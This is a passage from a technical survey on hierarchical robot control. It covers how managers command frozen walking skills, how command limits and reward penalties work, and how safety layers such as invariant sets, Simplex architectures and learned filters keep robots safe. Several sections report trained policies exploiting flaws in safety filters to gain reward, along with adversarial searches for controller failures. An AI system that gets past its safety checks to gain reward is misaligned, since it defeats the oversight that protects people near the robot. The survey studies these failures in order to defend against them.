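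A robot may be able to follow each of two commands separately but not together. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a skill for the Mini Cheetah, a 9-kilogram quadruped. The robot ran at up to 3.9 metres per second and spun at up to 5.7 radians per second, nearly a full turn each second, but it could not do both at once. Moving forward at speed v while turning at rate ω requires a sideways acceleration of vω, and friction can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. Reaching both top speeds together would require 22 metres per second squared, and therefore a friction coefficient of about 2.3, far higher than that of rubber on most floors. With a coefficient of 0.5, the robot could turn at only 1.3 radians per second when running at top speed, and about 45% of the combinations within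 the two limits would be physically impossible.

Impossible combinations also interfere with the skill's training. Margolis and colleagues started with low speeds and widened the range as the robot improved. One version widened the forward and turning ranges separately, so the robot often received commands to run fast and turn fast at the same time. Another used a grid of speed combinations, spaced 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second apart, and added a combination's neighbours only after the robot had followed both speeds in that combination well. The skill trained on the grid learned to follow a larger set of commands, however strictly the researchers defined success.

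Designers could also restrict a manager to the command combinations on the finished grid, which shows what the skill has learned. Margolis and colleagues did not try this, because a person steered their robot. Separate limits on each command can also be enough if they are narrow. When Lee and colleagues' robot moves forward and turns at its highest allowed speeds, it needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.25, which most floors provide but ice may not.

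Simple limits do not work for some commands. Lee and colleagues also tried a manager that specified which feet should touch the ground, but workable stepping patterns are sparse among the possible command values. They therefore trained a normalizing flow on known gaits and had the manager choose the flow's input, so that the permitted space followed the shape of the workable patterns. They eventually dropped the foot-contact commands for simplicity, since the robot performed about as well without them.

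### Commands on a sphere

Latent commands have no units, so engineers can't set limits by thinking about speeds or friction. *ASE* considers drawing them from a normal distribution and rejects the idea because the space would have no boundary. Commands far from the origin might produce poor movement, and a manager could choose them. Its skill therefore trains on commands spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The manager can output any vector z̄, but the skill receives

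z = z̄ / ‖z̄‖,

which has the same direction and a length of exactly 1. A manager that pushes its output ever further from the origin gains nothing extreme by doing so.

The discarded length still helps with exploration. When the manager's average output is near zero, a little random noise can turn the vector in any direction, so the character tries many kinds of movement. The same noise barely changes the direction once the average is far from zero. The average starts near zero in training and can move outwards as the manager finds commands that work.

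*ASE* gives a plausible reason for restricting latents to a sphere but does not compare the sphere with an unbounded space. The best support for bounding latents comes from robot-arm experiments by Im and colleagues, in which unbounded latents kept growing during training while success fell.

Familiar commands can still produce harsh movement. Stępień and colleagues used the same kind of sphere for Solo12, a real quadruped weighing about 2.5 kilograms. In trials of the version without a limit on foot forces, every command was on the sphere, but the robot still moved aggressively and jumped when it reached its target. Sometimes the motor electronics could not keep up with the acceleration and the robot shut down.

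### Gaps in the permitted space

A sphere protects against unfamiliar commands only if the skill has trained on all of it. CALM, a later system for animated characters, also uses a sphere, but its skill trains on the points that an encoder assigns to two-second clips of recorded movement. Points from the same recording lie close together, so the skill never trains on large areas of the sphere.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Uniformly Distributed Embedding Clusters of Stylistic Skills for Physically Simulated Characters*, measured the effect of these gaps. They sent CALM's skill first 512 commands from its encoder, then 512 random points on the sphere. For each frame of the original recordings, they found the most similar frame among the generated movements and scored the match. The table gives the percentage of recorded frames that scored above 0.5.

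| Skill and commands | Sword and shield recordings | More varied recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, encoder's commands | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| CALM, random commands | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' skill, random commands | 91.2% | 94.3% |

Liu and colleagues link CALM's decline to the gaps, where characters moved unnaturally and had trouble, for example, holding an alert posture. The score doesn't measure how often this happened, because it also falls when random commands produce good movement but don't cover all the recordings.

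Nobody has tested whether training drives managers toward these gaps. In a task that required knocking over an object, CALM's manager often toppled it with a wrist rotation instead of a proper blow. That might be an exploit, but Liu and colleagues don't report which part of the sphere the commands came from.

Their own skill has smaller gaps because of how they chose its training commands. They first spread one centre point per recording evenly over the sphere. They then trained the skill on a cloud of commands z around each centre u, with a density proportional to exp(κ u·z), where κ sets how tight the cloud is. The percentages fell to 60.8% and 54.1% without the clouds, and to 72.7% and 75.7% without the even spacing. A command between two clouds can still produce the wrong movement. *ASE* and CALM use the same shape of space, so a designer checking whether a command is safe needs to know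 where the training commands fell as well as where the boundary is.

### Rewards for staying close to familiar behaviour

Instead of forbidding commands, designers can change what the manager gains by sending them. The reward for natural movement in *ASE* comes from a discriminator, a network D trained alongside the skill to tell recorded movement from generated movement. Its output is near 1 for a change of pose that looks recorded. The designers then freeze it and give the manager the reward

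r = 0.9 · r_task − 0.1 · log(1 − D(s, s′)).

This reward depends on how the body moves, so it can discourage a bad movement whatever command caused it. That includes jitter from a sequence of individually reasonable commands, which the sphere cannot prevent.

The protection fails when jittery movement raises the task reward enough to outweigh the penalty. If a smooth movement has a D of 0.9 and a jittery one 0.5, the jitter lowers the manager's reward by about 0.16 points per step. The manager still comes out ahead if the jitter raises the task reward by more than 0.18. Natural movement can also be dangerous, as when a character runs off a ledge.

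A manager might exploit a frozen discriminator, since it is also a learned network. *ASE* notes that earlier policies trained against a frozen discriminator often found odd movements that it wrongly scored as natural. This problem largely disappeared when the manager acted through a learned skill, because it could no longer produce most of those movements.

Other designs penalize the commands themselves. Let p(c | s) be a prior over commands in state s, and μ(c | s) the manager's own distribution. The manager then maximizes its ordinary reward minus

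β · E[log μ(c | s) − log p(c | s)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the expectation is the divergence between the two distributions. The effect is like that of the entropy bonus in *LASER*, with the prior in place of uniform sampling: the best manager makes no command more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the prior, where R is the largest difference in return between commands in that state. The penalty therefore restrains a manager well when unusual commands bring small gains, and poorly when a fault is very profitable. A hard limit works the other way round, since it blocks even a hugely profitable command outside it and ignores everything inside.

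The penalty on the simulated football players' commands was of this general kind, and it does not seem to have hurt their play, since players trained with it won more often.

However, a narrow prior can stop a manager from doing its task. Liu and colleagues add a reward proportional to u·z to make a character perform a task in the style of one recording. Up to constants, this reward is the log density of the command z under the cloud around u, so it works like the part of the penalty that contains p. All the managers they tested reached their target in the style of a four-second run. But CALM's manager failed to do the task as required in the style of a 1.5-second sideways dodge, because its commands for the dodge all produced almost the same movement.

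### Limits on sequences

Limits on single commands still allow rapid reversals, which may be absent from a skill's training even if commands changed during it. Lee and colleagues' skill started each training episode with a random command and had a 0.5% chance of receiving a new one. If that chance applied at every step, a command lasted about four seconds on average. The probability of ten changes in a row, each a tenth of a second apart, would then be around 10⁻²³, so training would almost certainly never include such a sequence.

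Liu and colleagues saw this type of failure in c-ASE, which gives each recording its own sphere. Its manager chooses a recording's number and a point on that recording's sphere, so each choice on its own calls for a movement that the skill has practised. When the task was to knock over an object, the manager switched recordings so often that the character jittered and struggled to earn the task reward. This was drift, because performance on the task suffered. Liu and colleagues suspect that mixing numbers with vectors made the commands hard to explore, and that the skill could not move plausibly between recordings.

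A rate limit restricts how far a command can change at once:

|cₜ − cₜ₋₁| ≤ Δ.

If Lee and colleagues' turning command could change by at most 0.25 radians per second each time the manager updated it, going from full left to full right would take one second instead of a tenth. This limit would prevent violent shaking but not every harmful rhythm. With the robot whose torso swings back after half a second, a manager could still reverse the turning direction every half second, though the command would swing only half as far.

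Sending commands less often is a cruder form of rate limit, and it can also improve task performance. Lee and colleagues compared their manager, which sent 10 commands a second, with one that sent 50, on 1,000 random simulated routes. The slower manager succeeded on 90.1% of routes of 5 to 10 metres, compared with 82.3% for the faster one. On routes of 10 to 20 metres, the figures were 76.3% and 39.7%. The slower manager probably explored better in training because each command lasted long enough to move the robot some distance. Sending commands less often also delays reactions, but only slightly here, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres between commands.

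Memory helps a manager produce smooth sequences of commands. Lee and colleagues' manager receives its own last three commands as input. Without the previous command, a manager can't compute how abruptly its next one changes, so it has difficulty learning from a penalty on abrupt changes. A skill can also have memory, as theirs does, and might learn to smooth out rapid reversals if its training includes them. But the response of a skill with memory also depends on earlier commands, so testing it on one command at a time reveals less.

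Lee and colleagues' manager also receives the skill's training reward, which is higher when the robot follows the commanded speed, uses little torque and moves its joints smoothly. A command that the skill follows badly therefore lowers the manager's reward. The robot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed by an average of 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.45 for a conventional planner using the same skill. The planner's largest errors came when its command changed abruptly or sent the robot too close to an obstacle, where the skill did not follow the command. The two systems differ in many ways, so the memory and the shared reward may explain only part of the gap.

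Sharing the skill's reward with the manager can create new incentives. One term in that reward grows with the product of commanded and actual speed. The term makes sense for a skill, which cannot choose its command, but a manager can earn more from it by commanding a higher speed.

### Retraining both layers

Joint retraining changes the skill as well as the commands. In Grislain and colleagues' system, a planner generates images of how the scene should look as the task progresses, and a controller moves a robot arm to match each one in turn. Nobody can write down limits for such images, so the system relies on retraining both layers on its own successful episodes. The planner learns from scenes the controller has reached, and the controller learns from the movements it made while following the planner's images.

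In a simulated test with five instructions in a row, the robot completed an average of 2.69 before retraining and 4.28 after three rounds. Some of that gain came from more data. To control for this, Grislain and colleagues replaced the original demonstrations with an equal number of the robot's own successes and retrained each layer separately. The mismatch in the table is the distance, in pixel values, between the last planned image and the scene the robot reached.

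| Layers retrained | Instructions completed | Final mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.69 | 16.7 |
| Planner only | 2.45 | 14.6 |
| Controller only | 2.86 | 15.6 |
| Both | 2.89 | 12.8 |

Commands that a skill can carry out do not always complete the task. Retraining only the planner made its images easier to reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. An image leaves out details such as how firmly the gripper holds an object, which the old controller had learned to fill in from human demonstrations.

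The retrained controller was also more specialized. When given images from human demonstrations instead of the planner's, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original controller. Joint retraining shifts the controller's training data towards one manager's commands, which reduces drift under that manager but may increase it if the manager is replaced.

Lee and colleagues tried alternating between training the manager and the skill, found only marginal improvement, and left it out. Their skill had already trained on every speed the manager could command, so there may have been little mismatch left to remove.

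### What the restrictions cost

Restricting a manager's commands does not always reduce its performance. The clipped box-carrying manager and the tennis manager with its latent barrier both succeeded more often than the same managers without limits. *ASE* reports a more mixed result. It compares managers that use its skill with policies trained from scratch, with returns scaled so that the highest possible is 1.

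| Task | From scratch | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword tip | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Move at a given speed | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.82 |

This drop in return comes from using the whole skill, not from the sphere alone. The policies trained from scratch did better on four tasks, often by moving unnaturally. In the location task, for example, the character threw itself towards the target with erratic, energetic movements. Some of the lost return was therefore reward for behaviour that the designers did not want and that the restriction was meant to prevent. The rest may come from useful movements that the skill never learned, but the returns don't show how large that share is.

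Stępień and colleagues' limits on foot force had a mixed effect on accuracy. In simulation, the average distance from the target fell from 14.4 to 11.5 centimetres for a humanoid and stayed at 3.5 for Solo12. When Solo12's skill imitated a dog, the distance rose from 20.0 to 26.6. On the real Solo12, it rose from 7.3 to 9.0 centimetres over 20 trials, which could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues let the manager command at most 2 metres per second, although the skill reached 5 on flat ground. The robot might not have been able to use the extra speed, because its manager receives a map that extends only 3 metres ahead. That gives it 1.5 seconds to react at 2 metres per second and 0.6 seconds at 5.

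## What a trusted safety layer must guarantee

Limits and penalties keep a manager from exploiting some of a skill's faults. A safety layer has a harder task because it must keep the robot safe whatever the manager commands.

### A set of states the robot never leaves

Let f give the robot's next state, and let w be any disturbance that the designers want to allow for, such as a push or a wet floor. A frozen skill S can serve as a safety layer if there is a set Ω of states, none of which counts as a failure, such that

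f(s, S(s, c), w) is in Ω for every s in Ω, every permitted command c and every permitted disturbance w.

Control engineers call Ω an invariant set. A robot that starts in Ω is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. The condition doesn't depend on how often the manager sends each command, so it doesn't involve the density ratio K. It covers every sequence of commands because it holds at each step separately.

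Ω has to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, when a robot running towards a wall is too close to stop, it has not yet crashed, but no command can prevent the collision.

A low-level skill typically gets the most reward when the robot moves at the commanded speed. Training maximizes the average reward, which a very rare fall barely changes, so it does little to rule such falls out. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, raise the same objection to methods that cap the expected harm from failures, because a robot can stay under the cap and still have a rare catastrophe. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

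### A cart that can always stop

One can check the guarantee by hand for a simple enough machine, such as a cart rolling towards a wall at speed v with d metres left to go. Its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The safe set contains every state in which d is at least v²/(2b).

Ten times a second, a manager commands an acceleration. A small program predicts the position and speed the cart would have a tenth of a second later. If that state is in the safe set, the program passes the command on. If not, it applies the brakes fully.

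Only full braking needs a proof, since the program checks every other command before the cart obeys it. In a time t of full braking, the cart covers vt − bt²/2 metres and slows to v − bt. The spare distance afterwards is

(d − vt + bt²/2) − (v − bt)²/(2b) = d − v²/(2b),

which is the same as before. The cart therefore stays in the safe set until it stops, and it stops before it hits the wall.

Suppose that b is 2 and the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, 1.3 metres from the wall. The manager commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, the cart would be 1.095 metres from the wall but would need 1.1025 metres to stop. The program therefore brakes instead, and would do so even if the manager were rewarded only for hitting the wall.

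The proof applies to a model of the cart. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 1.5, a cart with 1 metre left at 2 metres per second hits the wall at 1 metre per second. Using 1.5 in the program restores the guarantee for any braking of at least 1.5, and the only drawback is that the cart brakes earlier on a dry floor.

A skill trained to follow speed commands has no such rule. If it tracked a forward command perfectly, the cart would hit the wall at the commanded speed. Some walking skills ignore commands near a ledge, but nobody has shown that they do so in every state.

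### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

The cart's program is a small version of the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an advanced controller that runs the system and a decision module that can hand control to a simpler baseline controller. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, but not the advanced controller. In a robot, the manager and the skill together could be the advanced controller, so nobody would have to prove anything about either network.

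In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain a neural controller while the system runs and let it take back control. They apply the design to a ground rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to certify the baseline too. Their system checks each new plan before acting on it and can fall back on the last plan that passed. They proved the architecture safe and tested it on teams of robots and on groups of F-16 aircraft, where neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands but the aircraft never collided. The proof depends on accurately predicting what a plan will do, which is easier for an aircraft several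 hundred metres from its neighbours than for a robot's foot landing on gravel.

Before each action, a predictive safety filter simulates that action followed by a fallback policy. If the simulated robot reaches a known safe state within a fixed time, the filter lets the real robot take the action. Otherwise, it applies the fallback immediately.

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that drove to a goal among pillars or circled inside a walled square. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is still safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate, and the other simulated the fallback. They then trained new driving policies with each filter in place for 100,000 or 150,000 steps. With the estimate alone, the car hit a pillar or crossed a wall in some runs, although fewer than with two standard methods. With the simulation, none of the five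 training runs on either task had a violation.

Both filters used the same kind of learned fallback, so the difference in their results came from checking the fallback's plan. That check had two advantages it may not have on a walking robot. First, a car is safe once it stops, whereas a humanoid cannot simply stop mid-stride and falls if it loses power. Second, the car was tested in a simulator, so a simulated forecast could match its environment exactly.

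Oh and colleagues also proved that any policy trained behind a perfect filter stays safe throughout training, and that the best policy behind the filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy without it. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest possible invariant set. A manager could not exploit such a filter, however much reward a crash might bring. Real filters are imperfect, and Bao and colleagues found that the guarantees of humanoid safety filters hold only when the filters' settings suit the task and surroundings.

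### Proving the condition for a neural network

Engineers can also try to verify a network itself. One method uses a certificate, a function B that is at most zero in the safe set and positive in every failure state. Engineers have to show that the controller can never take the robot from a state where B is at most zero to one where B is positive.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes how a computer can check a grid of states for violations, using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a condition requires a quantity to be negative, and it is −0.5 at one grid point. If the quantity changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it must be negative everywhere within 0.05 of that point. Enough overlapping neighbourhoods like this also cover every state between the grid points.

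The number of grid points grows steeply with the size of the state. With ten values for each number in the state, the cart needs 100 grid points. A quadruped with 12 joints needs 36 numbers for the positions and speeds of its joints and body, which makes 10³⁶ points. More efficient methods can skip much of the grid, but the growth is still steep. According to Oh and colleagues, the largest safe set can be computed exactly only up to about six continuous dimensions.

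The 2025 paper's own method verifies certificates while the system runs. This avoids checking states the robot never visits, but it may find a violation only when the robot is close to it, so the robot still needs a fallback. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet achievable. It recommended combining partial verification with testing and a Simplex-style monitor.

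### Guarantees for skills under a planner

One line of work gives formal guarantees for the two-layer design itself. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) and developed it in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025). In their setup, an agent crosses a building of rooms while enemies move between them. For each exit direction, reinforcement learning trains a skill for leaving the room that way without getting caught. An algorithm then computes a planner that chooses an exit whenever the agent enters a room.

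The planner needs an estimate of how likely each skill is to succeed. The rooms are too complicated to analyse directly, so the method learns a small model of each room along with the skill. The model has a finite number of states, and a computer can calculate the skill's value in it exactly. A successful exit after j steps counts as γʲ, so the value of a route is the product of the values in its rooms.

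Let L be the average distance between the model's prediction of the next state and what actually happens, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap at all. Then

average difference between real value and predicted value ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

The researchers can estimate L from simulated runs to any chosen level of confidence.

Combining the skills undermines this bound, because L is an average over the states visited in training. In the paper's example, training starts the agent anywhere in a room with equal probability. Under the planner, the agent enters through the top or bottom door and heads for the exit on the right, so it may never visit the left side. If the model is accurate on the left and poor near the doors, L overstates the model's accuracy where the agent goes. A manager's commands similarly change which states a walking skill operates in.

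The 2025 theorem shows when the guarantee survives. Training in each room must cover every state that the combined system keeps visiting, and the method must also learn a model of where agents enter. If E is the average error of that entrance model, and L now averages over the rooms and directions that the planner uses, then

difference between real and predicted value ≤ (E + K′L) × (average episode length)/(1 − γ).

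The theorem proves that the constant K′ exists but does not give its value. K′ presumably depends, as K did in the earlier bound, on how much more often the combined system visits some states than training did.

This limits the forecast's error, but not the number of failures. If the planner correctly predicts that the agent will get caught 60% of the time, the error is zero. The forecast also averages over starting states and chance, so it gives no information about the worst case.

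The bounds were too loose to be useful in the experiments. The estimates of L ranged from 0.32 to 0.78. With γ at 0.99, even an L of 0.32 gives a limit of about 32 on the average difference, but the values lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1. A limit of 0.1 would require L to be about 0.001.

The measured results were better than the bounds suggest, at least in the video game Doom. Delgrange and colleagues trained the skills with eight enemies, then added more enemies without retraining.

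| Enemies at the start | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In a simpler grid world with nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value was 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010. Delgrange and colleagues consider this consistent because the prediction lies between the measured value and the 70% success rate, which ignores time. But the prediction is more than 40 times the measured value. Like the maze planner, this planner could favour routes whose values are overestimated.

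### Filters that are themselves learned

For robots that are too complex to verify, researchers often train the safety filter. *Agile But Safe* (2024) did this for a small quadruped that ran at up to 3.1 metres per second among obstacles. A fast policy runs towards the goal, and a network estimates whether the robot will get there without a collision. If the estimate is too close to failure, a slower recovery policy takes over and follows velocity commands to safety.

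The network learns a reach-avoid value V. Let ζ(s) be positive in a collision, let l(s) be zero or less at the goal, and let s′ be the next state under the fast policy. Then

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}}.

The minimum is zero or less if the robot is at the goal now or will reach it safely later, and the maximum makes V positive if the robot is in a collision now. V is therefore zero or less exactly when the fast policy will reach its goal without a collision on the way.

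V describes one policy, so a different fast policy would need a new network, however well engineers had tested the old one. The recovery stage searches for a velocity command that the network rates as safe and that brings the robot closer to the goal. That search optimizes against a learned estimate, so it could pick commands that the network wrongly rates as safe. The fast policy did not train against the network, so we can't tell from this system whether a policy would learn to exploit those mistakes.

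*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) identifies a weakness in some safety filters meant to work with any policy. Their safety estimates come from data in which the robot followed a policy aimed only at safety. In one task with a bag, that policy might never grasp the bag, so the network learns little about what happens when the robot drags it along a table. A task policy proposes that kind of action once the filter is in use.

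Safety filters can also confidently rate unfamiliar situations as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this with a filter that uses a learned model to predict how the scene will change, and treats high uncertainty in that model as a hazard. Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold, using a sample of familiar cases to control how often the filter raises a false alarm. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter detected hazards early and steered the arm back to familiar actions. The statistical guarantee applies to cases like those in the sample, but a policy trained against the filter would change which cases come up, and could in principle find unfamiliar situations where the model is wrongly certain.

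### Does training find a filter's errors?

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to testing this directly. In one experiment, a cart moves along a line with a maximum acceleration of 1 and must stay within one unit of the centre. The reward increases up to two units from the centre, so the policy gets more reward by breaking the safety rule than by obeying it. The filter receives the policy's proposed acceleration and determines what the cart actually does, much as a skill does with a command.

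They trained policies through several different filters. The table gives results for starting states from which the cart could stay safe.

| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule based on stopping distance | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned filter, frozen before the policy trained | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Learned filter with a quarter of the usual safety penalty | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Rule that ignores the limit on acceleration, strict setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
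| Rule that ignores the limit on acceleration, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The rule in the last two rows treats the cart as if it could change speed instantly. Rules of this type usually permit a speed of up to α times the distance left. With the loose setting, α is 3, so the cart could be moving at 1.5 when it is half a unit from the edge, but it would need 1.125 units to stop. With the strict setting, α is 0.5 and the cart can always stop, but it approaches the edge so slowly that it loses reward.

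The policy trained through the loose rule meets the decisive test for exploitation, because its return fell from −187.5 to −219.4 when the exact rule replaced the loose one. The weakened learned filter shows the same pattern. Restoring its full penalty lowered the return from −208.2 to −220.6, although returns with the weakened version varied by about 10 between runs. Neither case involves a frozen learned skill, since engineers designed the loose rule and the weakened filter was still learning while the policy trained. But in both cases, an ordinary policy with no instruction to attack anything got past a faulty safety layer because doing so earned a higher return.

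The frozen learned filter held up far better. Although a new policy had a strong incentive to get past it, only about one run in 5,000 was unsafe. This is encouraging for learned safety layers, but the cart's state has only two numbers and its command has one, so a network can learn the boundary almost perfectly. The filter had also trained on random commands covering the range a new policy might use. For their main results, Zhang, Singh and colleagues kept the safest of three late versions of each policy, which may hide some failures.

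A learned filter's reliability can also depend heavily on its training. When trained without data from a cautious backup policy, the filter kept the cart safe in 83.9% of runs on average. The reported spread is consistent with two training runs at 100% and a third at about 52%. Engineers who trained only one filter might get a good one and conclude that the method always works.

A policy does not always gain by exploiting a leak in the safety layer. In a test with a simulated car, cutting the safety penalty to a quarter lowered safety from 100% to 95.3%, but the return was slightly lower too, so the policy gained nothing from those failures.

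A game between quadrupeds tests a frozen filter on a much more complex robot. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. They then trained players through the filter in a game where the goal is to reach a touchdown line. In the version with one attacker and one defender, the players stayed safe in 87.9% of games. A real robot facing a human opponent stayed safe in eight of ten games as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

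A robot that broke a safety rule lost the game immediately, so these players had no incentive to find flaws in the filter and seem to have learned to work with it. When Wu and colleagues put the same filter on four kinds of player that had trained without it, those players stayed safe in only 69.1% to 76.6% of games, and one kind was no safer than before. A layer that protects some managers much better than others does not meet the invariance condition. The paper's theorem assumes a perfect filter and leaves guarantees for imperfect ones as an open question.

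Deliberate attacks can also get past a safety layer. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) searched for failures in policies that could switch to a learned safety policy. In the least successful case, the search found only 22.93% fewer unsafe states with this protection than without it. The paper suggests that no action could have saved the robot in some of those states, and that the failure detector had been trained only on failures from earlier attacks.

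A policy can also come to depend on the filter it trained with. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) removed the filter after training. Among the policies for simulated robots that control their acceleration, only two collided in the training scenes, and neither had practised imitating the filter's corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) discourages dependence by deducting reward whenever the filter has to change an action. In *SAFTER* (2026), which puts a filter above a quadruped's frozen walking skill, the managers still performed well on familiar maps with the filter switched off. Before replacing a safety layer, engineers should run the manager without it in simulation.

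### A tested skill alone, or as one layer among several

A skill cannot protect a robot from obstacles or stairs that the skill does not sense. Even for falls, which it can help prevent, nobody has found an invariant set for a learned walking skill on a full robot. The evidence for safety comes only from tests, and the cart example shows how quickly training can exploit a gap when doing so leads to reward. Engineers also tend to keep a skill and change the manager, so the tests may not cover the commands that the new manager sends.

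A tested skill can be very useful as one layer among several. Suppose it fails in one hazardous situation in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one situation in 100,000. But if half of the skill's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a wrong estimate of the robot's tilt, both fail in about one situation in 2,000. The second layer helps most when it uses different sensors and logic from the skill.

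A simple program above a walking controller can help a robot avoid restricted areas. In a simulated test with a humanoid, Zhang, Singh and colleagues marked off areas where people might stand. A walking policy trained without any safety terms stayed out of them in 80.4% of runs. Adding a rule that adjusted the policy's velocity commands near those areas raised this to 99.95%. That matched their learned filter, though with a return about 8% lower. Falls did not count as unsafe in this test, so the robot's balance still depended on the walking policy.

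The skill can also act as the fallback if a separate component checks its plan. The simulated car had no violations with a learned fallback because the filter predicted the plan's outcome before relying on it. For a legged robot, the prediction would have to allow for errors in the model of the ground and the motors, and the plan would have to end in a stable stance.

This division of work reduces what engineers need to know about the skill. Suppose a program uses the cart's rule to keep a robot away from the top of a staircase, and assumes the robot can always stop within 60 centimetres. The proof then requires only that the skill can stop the robot within that distance from any permitted speed, at any point in its stride and on any permitted floor. Testing cannot prove that either, but it is a much narrower claim than safety under every command. An adversary rewarded for long stopping distances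 could search for exceptions.
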